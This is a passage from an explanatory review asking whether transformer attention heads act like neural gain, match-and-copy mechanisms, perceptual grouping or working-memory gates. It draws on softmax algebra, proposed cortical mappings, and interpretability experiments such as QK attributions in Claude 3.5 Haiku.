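| The value at "blue" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| The head's whole output | 0.67 | 0.24 | 13.3 | 4.9 |

A multiplier on one key changes its relative weight and shifts the others' weights in the opposite direction. The derivation above covers this case, which matches the normalization model best.

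Lengthening the query multiplies every score by the same number and so raises every exponential to a power. This favours the position that already had the highest score, so "blue" loses half its weight even though its score has doubled. The ratio of "red" to "blue" grows from 2.7 to 7.4. Neuroscientists would call such a change in a tuning curve sharpening, because the responses no longer keep their proportions. In one exercise in *Tutorial 3*, students adjust two "gains" that multiply fixed patterns inside the softmax. The weights are nearly even when the gains are small and become sparser as the gains grow. The lesson therefore uses "gain" for both the finished weights and a setting that controls how concentrated they are.

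A model could also apply the same task more or less strongly by changing the length of only the task part of its query. Doubling that part squares each position's task factor, so a factor of 3 would become 9 and a factor of 0.5 would become 0.25.

Only a multiplier on the value or the output strengthens one signal without weakening its competitors in the same head. The matrices that compute values and outputs don't change after training, so a prompt can't increase this multiplier directly. Either the model would have to strengthen the feature at its source first, or a researcher would have to intervene, as in experiments that rescale whole heads.

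### Amplifying a feature where it already is

Gain in the brain makes a neuron respond more strongly to something that already drives it. To do the equivalent in the residual stream, a head has to strengthen a feature at a position that already contains it. The following formula, again derived from the definition of a head, shows when this happens.

Let s_i be the strength of a feature at position *i*, and suppose that the head's OV circuit returns the feature multiplied by λ and does not produce it from any other feature. The head then writes λ times the weighted sum of the feature's strengths at all the positions it reads. The model adds this to the vector that is already there, the basic step that *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) writes as a token plus its attention output. With *w* for the weight that position *i* gives to itself, the new strength is

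(1 + wλ)·s_i + λ·Σ_(j≠i) a_ij s_j

The first term is gain. If the head gives its own position a weight of 0.3 and λ is 2, it multiplies the feature by 1.6. If the weight is 0.5 and λ is −1, it halves the feature. The second term is the contribution from other positions, which is the only source of the feature if position *i* did not already contain it.

A head can apply gain even though the model adds its output, because adding something proportional to what is already there is the same as multiplying it. The combined gain of several heads depends on which layers they are in. If three heads in one layer each add 20% of a feature's incoming strength, they multiply it by 1.6. In successive layers, the same three heads multiply it by 1.2 three times, or about 1.73.

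If layer normalization divides the stream by N before the head reads it, the factor becomes 1 + wλ/N, ignoring the learned scale. With N = 4, the head in the first example multiplies the feature by only 1.15. Normalization also cancels any growth that all features share, so the head has to return the relevant feature with a larger λ than the rest.

Strict gain also requires that *w* not depend on the feature's strength. If a stronger "red" feature makes a position attend more to itself, doubling the feature will more than double what the head adds, and the proportions between weak and strong inputs will change. Information about the task must also be able to reach the position. Causal masking prevents this for "red" in the example prompt because the question comes later.

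### Mappings onto the cortex

Two theoretical papers suggest how brain tissue might carry out the steps of an attention head. In both, gain is the last step, in which a normalized match between query and key multiplies a value.

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, treat the activity of a hypercolumn, a small block of cortex that handles one part of a sensory map, as a token. In their account, the block's layers of cells together perform the computation of a transformer layer. Input from the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, reaches the block's middle layer, which passes on the values. Feedback carrying goals and predictions arrives near the surface and acts as the query, while sideways connections from neighbouring blocks supply the keys. The branches of neurons detect matches between query and key, inhibitory cells make the matches compete, and the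 resulting gain controls how much of the value gets through.

Their query suits the gain account well, because it gives the goal a physical source separate from the input. König and Negrello call the mapping speculative and do not claim that the cortex literally computes the transformer's equations. They offer no new experiments, but they predict that a change of context should alter the gain of neurons in the upper and deep layers more than in the middle layer. Manipulating the input to the middle layer should change what information is available without necessarily changing where it goes. They also predict that signals of a match should come first, then competitive inhibition, then a change in how strongly the values get through.

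Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose a more explicit circuit made of microcolumns, narrow groups of about 100 neurons. Pyramidal cells (the cortex's main excitatory neurons) near the surface compare a query with a key, and deeper ones multiply the result by a value. Granier and Senn cite recordings that support several parts of the circuit.

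| Step in a head | Proposed counterpart | Evidence that Granier and Senn cite |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing query and key | Upper cells multiply inputs that reach two different sets of branches | Such multiplication occurs in deep cells |
| Dividing by a total | Inhibition among the upper cells | Divisive normalization occurs in the upper layers |
| Multiplying the value | Upper cells set the gain of deep cells | Silencing upper cells with light changed the gain of deep cells |
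| Summing the weighted values | One type of deep cell pools the activity of another | Connections between the two types run in one direction |
| Adding the heads | Cells in the thalamus add up input from several cortical areas | Single thalamic cells combine input from different areas |

Experiments directly support the gain step in neurons, but nobody has shown that the steps work together as self-attention. The evidence for the first row is also indirect, because it comes from the deep cells and not from the upper cells that would make the comparison.

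Granier and Senn also had to change the formula, using linear attention because softmax "appears hard to implement neuronally". Linear attention passes queries and keys through a function that makes them positive, multiplies them together and divides by a total. Without softmax's exponential, a task term added to a score does not generally become a multiplier. Their circuit therefore supports gain on the value but not the derivation that likens softmax to the normalization model.

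The circuit also needs a microcolumn for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the input's length. Granier and Senn find a good fit with the part of mouse cortex that handles the whiskers, which has 33 larger columns with room for about 33 microcolumns each. By the same arithmetic, one head that read 1,000 tokens would need a million microcolumns, or about 100 million neurons, which is roughly ten times the figure they use for the entire mouse cortex.

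The two mappings disagree on basic points. König and Negrello send the query to the outermost branches of the pyramidal cells, while Granier and Senn send the key there. A head is a group of neurons within a column in the first proposal and an entire cortical area in the second. The overall resemblance is less impressive when the parts can be matched so freely. Both papers assume that gain does the final weighting, and they take that assumption from older work on neurons, not from anything about transformers.

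### Reward and gaze in Pac-Man

Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, compared a transformer's attention with monkeys' gaze. Two monkeys played an adapted version of the game, and a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer learned to predict which way a monkey would turn at each junction, with 87.7% accuracy. Its training data did not include gaze, but the parts of the maze it attended to most tended to be close to where the monkey was looking. Its attention predicted gaze better than the tiles that ten people marked as most relevant to the monkey's decision.

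In the first layer, one head attended mostly to Pac-Man. The other attended to objects roughly according to their reward, giving fruit and frightened ghosts more weight than dangerous ghosts. The second layer responded to how each object related to Pac-Man's location. A revised abstract of the paper describes reward-driven attention as a gain modulator.

The 2024 model supports this description only in part. Lin and colleagues condensed the network into a formula in which an object's attention is a share based on its reward plus a share based on its relation to Pac-Man. The sum comes after softmax, so reward adds a fixed amount of attention and does not multiply the other share. The first layer does something closer to gain. It scores each patch by adding a term for the maze and a term for the objects on it, and softmax turns this sum into a product. But Lin and colleagues found that the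 maze term made a negligible difference in most cases. The query in that layer also comes from a learned token that is identical in every game, so the multiplier for an apple is fixed after training, whatever the monkey's current goal.

The study recorded eye movements, not neural activity, so it can't show that reward multiplied any response in the brain. *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of eye tracking and language models, warns that similarity between model attention and gaze may reflect shared structure without a shared mechanism.

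### Objections to the gain account

Gain in the brain can raise or lower the activity of a whole population of neurons, whereas a head's attention weights must sum to 1. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a constraint on transformers, because a head can't reduce all its weights at once. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, describe the same limit geometrically, with the weighted sum always lying within the convex hull of the value vectors. If no value contains more than 10 units of "red", for example, no set of weights can produce 11. An attention weight can weaken a value or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Any absolute increase has to come from the head's fixed matrices or from adding the output to the residual stream.

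The missing σ has a similar effect. In the earlier example of neurons that prefer upward and downward motion, doubling the drive from a lone stimulus raised the response by 9%. With σ set to zero, the doubling would have no effect, because the numerator and denominator would both double. Moving attention from one of two competing stimuli to the other would still double the response. Removing σ therefore eliminates attention's effect only when a stimulus has no competition, and a head almost always has several positions available. A resting token with a value vector near zero can also stand in for σ, as long as its score stays steady.

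The sizes of the effects may differ too. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reports that firing typically increases by 20–30% when attention falls on a neuron's receptive field. In softmax, adding 0.22 to a score multiplies its exponential by 1.25, but the formula also allows adding 5, which multiplies it by 148. The comparison is loose because the brain figure describes responses after normalization, while the exponential is computed before it. Lindsay also reports that the effects of spatial and feature-based attention appear to add, whereas softmax would multiply the effects of two such terms. Two effects of 25% give 50% when added and 56% when multiplied, so the difference would be hard to detect in noisy recordings.

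Brains and attention heads differ more in where the control signal comes from. In the brain, the goal can come from a separate region that stays active after the cue has gone, whereas a head computes its query from the same stream that carries the content. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) states that ordinary self-attention is not grounded in biology, and its model adds a memory that guides attention alongside the current input. In a language model, the prompt partly serves as a separate source for the goal, since the instruction is in a different place from the text it applies to. But by the time the instruction affects a query, earlier layers may have combined it with other information at that position.

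The hardest objection to the gain account is that a head does not multiply the original representation. In a recording from area V4, attention changes the response of the neuron that represents the stimulus. In the example prompt, the question leaves the representation at "red" unchanged and changes only the strength of the copy that reaches the last position. One possible reply draws on Granier and Senn's circuit, which has a separate group of deep cells for each pair of tokens. The message from "red" to the last position would then be the firing of particular neurons, and attention would multiply that firing without changing what the neurons respond to. A transformer and a cortex could therefore apply the same gain, although the transformer would have no lasting unit in which to observe it. This reply works only if the brain keeps separate copies of a value for different receivers, which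 no experiment cited by Granier and Senn establishes.

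## The case that attention heads match and copy

According to researchers who study the internals of trained language models, an attention head compares features at one position with features at the positions it can read, attends where they match, and copies the content it finds there. They rarely describe heads in terms of gain. In their account, a task changes what the head attends to by changing the features on one side of the comparison. Supporters of this account have tested it by altering individual features inside trained models, whereas the parallels between heads and the cortex rest mostly on algebra.

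### Induction heads

The account goes back to induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and makes "Sally" more likely as the next token. For this to work, the key at "Sally" must encode that "Aunt" came before it. A head in an earlier layer supplies this by copying information about each token to the position after it.

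In the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah restated the circuit in terms of features. The earlier head turns a feature X into prev(X), which means "the previous token was X". The induction head matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key. Its OV circuit then turns any feature Y at the matched position into say(Y), which makes the model more likely to produce Y.

Matching and copying are largely independent, so the rule works for pairs of tokens the model has never seen together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, where memorised phrases can't help.

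Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads in larger models match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Across the models they followed through training, most of this ability appeared in a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlations to support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

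### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention weight shows that a head attended to "Sally" but not why. Kamath and colleagues approach this question with QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Because a score is linear in the query and in the key, multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula in full, and in simplified notation it is

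score = Σ_m Σ_n z_m · z′_n · S_mn + bias terms

Here z_m is the strength of feature *m* at the query position, and z′_n is the strength of feature *n* at the key position. For each pair of features, S_mn is a fixed number that depends only on their directions and the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues also include error terms.

For example, in the prompt about the red ball and the blue cube, suppose the last position contains the features "asks for a colour" and "ball", each with strength 2. "Red" and "blue" both contain "colour word" with strength 1, and "red" also contains "describes the ball" with strength 1. S is 0.5 for the two pairs in the table and zero for all others.

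| Query feature | Key feature | Score added at "red" | Score added at "blue" | Score added at "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "asks for a colour" | "colour word" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "ball" | "describes the ball" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These totals are the scores used in the earlier examples. Removing "ball" from the query would lower the score of "red" to 1, and "red" and "blue" would then each receive a weight of 0.42.

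A real score has far more terms, so the method is useful only if a few of them dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that the interactions in one head were quite sparse, and that one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other between two positions in an example text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the score by components of the weights, and *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains a sparse mask to find the pairs that matter.

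### How much each head carries

A high score matters only if the head then moves something that affects the answer. Kamath and colleagues measure this with head loadings, which divide the influence of one feature on another among the heads that carry it. For a source feature *s* in one layer and a target feature *t* in the next,

head loading = z_s · z_t · (d_s W_OV d_tᵀ) · a

where z_s and z_t are the features' strengths, d_s and d_t are their directions, and *a* is the attention weight that the target's position gives to the source's position. The term in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The loadings of all the heads in a layer add up to attention's share of the influence. The MLP and the residual connection supply the rest.

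The two features must be in adjacent layers because the number of paths through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder for every layer, so that only one attention step separates a source from its target. But the influence passing through MLPs is then no longer linear, so a link found on one prompt may not hold on another.

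### Aunt Sally

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Head loadings identified a small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the last position. According to the QK attributions, these heads favoured names, especially those of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of all heads. The values at "Sally" stayed intact, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. But the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the match caused the copying, at least on this prompt. They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

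The method also showed how information about "Aunt" reached the first "Sally". Heads at "Sally" attended to "Aunt" mainly because "first name" features in the query matched features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. The heads then wrote a feature meaning "the last token was Aunt". This match depended on content, although one might expect a head that always reads the previous token to rely on position. The analysis left out positional information, which Kamath and colleagues think could matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

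In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the query and key matched in two ways. The query feature "Mary" matched the key feature "token after Mary", and the query feature "name of aunt or uncle" matched the same feature in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. The query's constant bias also matched features for names in general, so these heads tended to attend to names whatever else the query contained. If each match adds 1 to the position's attention score, the two together multiply the exponential of that score by about 7.4.

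### Opposites

Unlike the Aunt Sally prompt, the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") contains an instruction, so it can show how a task changes what a head matches. Haiku completes it with "grand" ("big"). Kamath and colleagues found "opposite" features in the queries of the heads that linked "small" to "large". When they suppressed these features in the query, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". They had not altered "petit" itself, so the task feature in the query helped determine what the heads did with that word. Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

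In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied an English version of the prompt in GPT-2, a much smaller model. They first trained the model to switch off most of its attention. This left an average of 0.22% of the connections between positions, and the model still predicted text almost as well as before. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five of the remaining connections carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". In the original model, the same share involved more than 40 heads.

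Draye and colleagues describe their result as agreeing with the French result, but they found the "opposite" features in the keys. The queries depended mainly on features for tokens in brackets. Either arrangement is possible, because "opposite" comes before the adjective in both prompts and so can affect both the adjective's position and the last position. The models are also very different, and each finding comes from a single prompt. Together, the findings support matching but don't establish whether the queries or the keys usually carry the information about the task.

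The antonym case also shows that "copy" is too narrow a word. The heads read "small" and contributed to "large". *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports heads in a range of models whose OV circuits turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". It is more accurate to say that a head matches features and then applies a fixed transformation to what it finds, which in a copying head preserves the content.

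### Choosing an answer

In another test, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, choosing option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. The heads that carried "B" to the answer matched a "correct answer" feature in the keys with a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer such a question. The query's bias also favoured correct answers, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to them in any context.

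Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys across the tokens of option B. In two further tests, they also strengthened it across option A or option C. They report that these changes altered the model's answer, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) extends the finding from one question to 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, and its answer-selection heads gave higher scores to the correct option. In a typical answer-selection head, the "correct answer" and "need a multiple-choice answer" features interacted far more strongly than 1,000 random feature pairs did on average.

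The match explains how the model outputs its answer, but not how the rest of the model worked out which option was relevant before these heads acted. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" feature back to features for "1945" and "end of World War II", but errors in the autoencoders' reconstructions hid the earlier steps.

The account also has difficulty explaining how models answer when the options come before the question, because causal masking then prevents the model from marking an option as correct as it reads it. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, another LessWrong post, examined three Llama 3 models, each on a type of question that it answered with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. Each model used nearly the same heads in both orders, so the post argues that a "correct answer" feature can't be the main mechanism. It acknowledges that the same heads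 could take part in two different circuits. For example, when the question comes last, its features could enter the query and match the content of an option directly. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reliance on a "correct answer" feature than against matching in general.

Matching plays a different role in yes-or-no questions. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Different heads attend from the colour word to "banana" in the two cases. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the scores of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads, while "red" does the reverse. The concordance heads write a "plausible property" feature, and the discordance heads write a "discordant statement" feature.

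Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads played similar roles when Haiku checked whether 18 + 5 = 23. The relevant information here is whether two things match, which neither position contained on its own.

### Loose matching and literal copying

Most of these studies began with prompts that researchers had chosen. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that starts from a head and shows what it attends to across a broad range of texts. For any pair of tokens, the tool can list the feature pairs that contribute to the attention score. It can also run OV attributions, which trace features in the head's output to the features at the attended token that produce them.

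One of the heads they examined in Haiku performs induction on rhymes. When one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break as literally as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". These heads show, in a large model, the loose matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

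But copying does not have to be literal. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished token heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. When a word has several tokens, token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning.

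In Llama 2, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but the model could still translate and give synonyms. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Ablating the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. The division was broadly similar in three other models, although ablating token heads had less clear effects in one of them.

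Feucht and colleagues also moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Moving the outputs of another group, called function vector heads, changed the output language but not the meaning. The task and the content can therefore reach the last position through different heads. The two groups were related but distinct, and in both Llama models the same head scored highest in each group.

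It remains unclear how much of attention works like induction. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of features. Roughly 1,000 induction features, including ones for surnames and for syllables that start with C or K, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. But the rebuilt patterns did not match the originals closely enough, and they treat the result as preliminary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, found induction features and two other families, which track short-range and long-range context.

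### A head on one task and on ordinary text

The answer-selection head looks less specialised in HeadVis. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues examined examples that included sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In these examples, the head's keys contained features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and its queries contained features for being about to produce such content. The active features differed between examples, but the OV circuit always copied the content the head attended to.

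These "relevant content" features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brings them close together, which suggests that the head has one general job. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess, because they checked only a handful of examples and could not describe the job precisely enough to test it. The label "relevant" is also so broad that it could cover almost anything the head attends to.

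Another head in the same study has several functions. Earlier work had identified it as a line-width head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps calculate line length. HeadVis showed that it also joins the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same for years, which the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three functions.

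This makes it hard to label each head with one function, but it is less of a problem for the matching account, since all three jobs could involve matching. A head can write many directions to the residual stream, so later layers can distinguish its jobs. Some jobs are also spread over several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each attention feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

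The line-width head also shows a limit of QK attributions. They paired "1" with the three digits that followed, which would apply to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had suggested. A list of matching features can therefore explain individual examples without giving a rule that predicts new ones.

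Luger and colleagues could only partly explain another head, which tends to attend from a country to cities outside it. They conclude more generally that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on ordinary text. This doesn't undermine the Aunt Sally or multiple-choice experiments as accounts of what happened on those prompts. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their roles on a particular prompt and don't expect them to play only those roles elsewhere.

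### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of every other position. A head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" matches well or because the other tokens match badly. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to A if A is present and otherwise to B. The head could do this by giving A a higher score than B, and a researcher who looked at one pair of tokens at a time would miss the rule.

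Competition of this kind may be common. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 with simple rules that link each head's input features to its output features. Even in the first layer, more than a third of these rules had at least one distractor, a feature that suppresses the expected response to another feature.

The algebra offers a partial reply. For two positions *j* and *k* that the same query reads, softmax gives

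ln(a_j / a_k) = score_j − score_k

with both scores already scaled. The difference between the scores is again a sum over pairs of features, so attributions can fully explain why a head prefers one position to another. In the table of scores above, the "colour word" match adds 1 to both "red" and "blue" and cancels out. The "ball" match accounts for the entire preference for "red". But a query that reads 1,000 positions has 999 possible competitors for each one, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter.

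### The multiplier that remains

The matching account still needs a multiplier, since the attention weight scales everything in the formula for head loadings. A supporter of the gain account could therefore say that in the antonym experiment, the "opposite" feature in the query supplies the task's multiplier at "petit", and that suppressing the feature removes this multiplier.

Matching explains the multiplier by identifying the query and key features that produce it. But the result can be more than a stronger or weaker version of the original signal, as when the heads in the antonym prompt helped turn "small" into "large".

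## The case that self-attention resembles something other than gain

Self-attention takes every query, key and value from the same sequence. Some researchers compare it to brain processes that do something other than amplify signals, such as grouping a scene into objects or gating working memory. Others argue that self-attention can't work like human attention without feedback. Much of the evidence comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token.

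### Grouping by similarity

People tend to see a line of red dots among blue ones as a single group. Gestalt psychologists in the early twentieth century thought this grouping happened automatically, before attention. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that attention heads do much the same thing.

They interpret the dot product of a query and a key as a measure of how similar two tokens are. The head then adds to each token an average weighted mostly towards tokens like it, so similar tokens grow more alike. They identify this as one step of relaxation labelling, an older method in computer vision that revises the interpretation of each point in an image to fit its neighbours.

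Suppose two patches contain 10 and 6 units of "red". Each gives half its attention to itself and half to the other, and the head copies the feature unchanged. Both patches receive 8 units, which are added to what they already have, so their new strengths are 18 and 14. Gain would have kept the ratio between them at 1.67, but here it falls to 1.29.

Mehrani and Tsotsos tested five families of vision transformer on 1,800 images of simple shapes in four rows. Alternate rows differed in one property, such as hue, orientation or size. For each channel (one number in the output vector) of an attention module, they calculated a grouping index:

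GI = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

A₁ and A₂ are the average outputs at the two groups of shapes, so averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. In the standard model, ViT, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every property, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. It was also clearly above zero in nearly all layers of the other models.

This is weak evidence for grouping in particular. A channel that responded to hue would give different averages for red and green shapes even if no patch had read from any other. Feature-based attention to one of the groups would also raise the index. A more direct test would check whether the members of a group are more alike in the module's output than in its input.

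In the other experiment, Mehrani and Tsotsos looked for attention in vision transformers and mostly failed to find it. They reason that because these models have no feedback, the models could implement only bottom-up attention, which is driven by the stimulus. A module that implements bottom-up attention should highlight an item that differs from everything around it. They tested this on 2,514 artificial grids and 2,001 photographs, each with one odd item. They averaged each module's output over its channels to make a map, then searched the map for the odd item, from the highest peak downward.

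For most models, these maps found the odd item in the grids no more often than chance. In the photographs, the strongest response to a distractor exceeded the strongest response to the target in every layer of every model, except in some later layers of two versions of one design. Maps of the residual stream after the module added its output did better on the grids, roughly matching convolutional models that predict which parts of an image stand out.

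But a module's output at a patch is made up of information from the other patches. If every patch attended strongly to the odd item, the output would change across the whole image and might not peak at the item. Mehrani and Tsotsos also left out the class token, an extra token that collects information for the final answer, although selection might matter most there. They defend their measure by correctly noting that a module's output is what affects later layers, but measuring where heads write reveals little about which patches they read.

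### Similar and dissimilar tokens

A head does not compare tokens directly. Its score is x_i W_QK x_jᵀ, and the learned matrix in the middle can match any feature with any other. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, makes this visible by writing the score as a sum over modes:

score = Σ_m σ_m (x_i · u_m)(x_j · v_m)

Each mode pairs a direction u_m in the token that receives information with a direction v_m in the token that supplies it, and σ_m is the strength of the pairing. Tokens that share a feature attend to each other if the two directions are the same, but if the directions differ, an image patch showing a wheel could attend to one showing a road.

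In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) applied this decomposition to a range of models. Some modes linked parts of an object, and others linked the foreground to the background. In many of the models, especially those with a classification objective, early layers attended more to similar tokens and late layers increasingly attended to dissimilar ones. They interpret the early pattern as grouping and the late one as the use of context. The grouping account therefore seems to fit early layers much better than late ones.

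*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) also separates what a token contains from where it is. It averages the vectors at each position over many images to get a positional part, and treats what remains after removing the overall mean as content. In two models and 5,000 images, content-content matches dominated the interaction between queries and keys, followed by content-position matches. Individual heads specialised in different kinds of match, including position-position matches. Grouping by visual similarity doesn't explain the heads that specialise in position-position matches.

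There is stronger evidence that some vision transformers group objects as people do. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, had 72 students look at a dot in the centre of a photograph and judge whether a second dot lay on the same object. They also trained a small network to make the same judgement from a vision model's final vectors at the two dots. The table shows four models, all trained on large datasets.

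| Model | Training | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | DINOv3, without labels | 91.9% |
| Transformer | With labels | 72.2% |
| Convolutional network | With labels | 67.4% |
| Convolutional network | Imitating a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |

The students were right 90% of the time on average. The DINOv3 transformer also best predicted which trials people were slow on. But a convolutional network, which has no attention heads, still scored 86.7% after learning to imitate a transformer, and two transformers of the same type differed by almost 20 points. So this likeness to people depends heavily on what a model has learned to represent. Self-attention may make such representations easier to learn, but a network without it can also have them.

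Grouping and gain can also work together. The students in Adeli and colleagues' experiment responded faster when both dots were on the same object. Psychologists explain this by saying that attending to part of an object helps a person select the whole. If so, grouping would determine which signals receive the gain.

### Gates for working memory

Working memory holds a few items for immediate use, such as the names of people one has just met. One family of models is based on the brain's frontostriatal circuits. In these models, clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold the items, and the basal ganglia and thalamus, deeper in the brain, open and close gates to them. Input gating determines whether an item enters memory and which cluster stores it. Output gating determines which stored item guides the next response.

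In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer would learn similar gates. They used a task from human research in which each step presents an instruction, a register (a named memory slot) and a symbol. The model first outputs whether the symbol matches the one stored in that register. It then replaces the stored symbol if the instruction is "Store" and keeps it if the instruction is "Ignore".

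| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | A | different | A | empty |
| Store | 1 | B | different | A | B |
| Ignore | 1 | C | different | A | B |
| Store | 1 | B | same | A | B |

The transformers had two layers with two heads each and no MLPs. After training, the key at each symbol carried the symbol, its instruction and its register. In the second layer, symbols with "Store" received 86.8% of the attention on average and symbols with "Ignore" received 0.4%. The query carried the register that the model needed to check.

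To test whether these vectors controlled the answer, Soni and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only selected routes through a model. When they replaced a symbol's key with one from a sequence in which "Store" had become "Ignore", attention moved away from that symbol in every case. When they changed the register in a key, attention moved to the symbol now stored most recently in the target register. Changing the register in the query moved attention to the other register's symbol. No change to the query made the model attend to an ignored symbol. They conclude that keys act as input gates and queries as output gates.

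Transformers did not learn these gates on every version of the task. In one control, each register and the "Ignore" instruction had their own sets of symbols, so the model could learn what to do with each symbol individually. It developed neither gate. In another, the registers still had separate symbols, but either set could appear with "Ignore", and the model learned input gating without output gating.

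Models that learned both gates also coped better with unfamiliar combinations. When training left out 5% of each register's symbols, they answered 99.7% of trials with new pairings correctly, compared with 88.6% and 77.2% for the two controls. Adding a third register reduced accuracy to 95.4%, even though a transformer can still read every earlier token. Training on two registers first made the three-register task much easier to learn, but the benefit was far smaller if the first task had not required gates. Soni and colleagues take this as support for the view that working memory is limited by the difficulty of learning to manage items as well as by storage space.

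### How a gate differs from gain

A gate either admits an item or blocks it, and in frontostriatal models it also sends the item to a particular address. Graded gain makes a signal somewhat stronger or weaker, so its competitors usually keep some influence. Softmax can produce either result. With two positions, a score difference of 1 gives a ratio of attention weights of 2.7 to 1, while a difference of 5.4 gives about 220 to 1, which is close to the ratio of attention on stored symbols to attention on ignored ones. A closed gate could therefore be gain with a very small multiplier.

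The patching experiments can't show whether the mechanism is more like gain or a gate, because they swapped one whole instruction for another. Gradually weakening the "Ignore" part of a key would be more informative. A gradual return of attention would suggest gain, while a jump at some threshold would suggest a gate.

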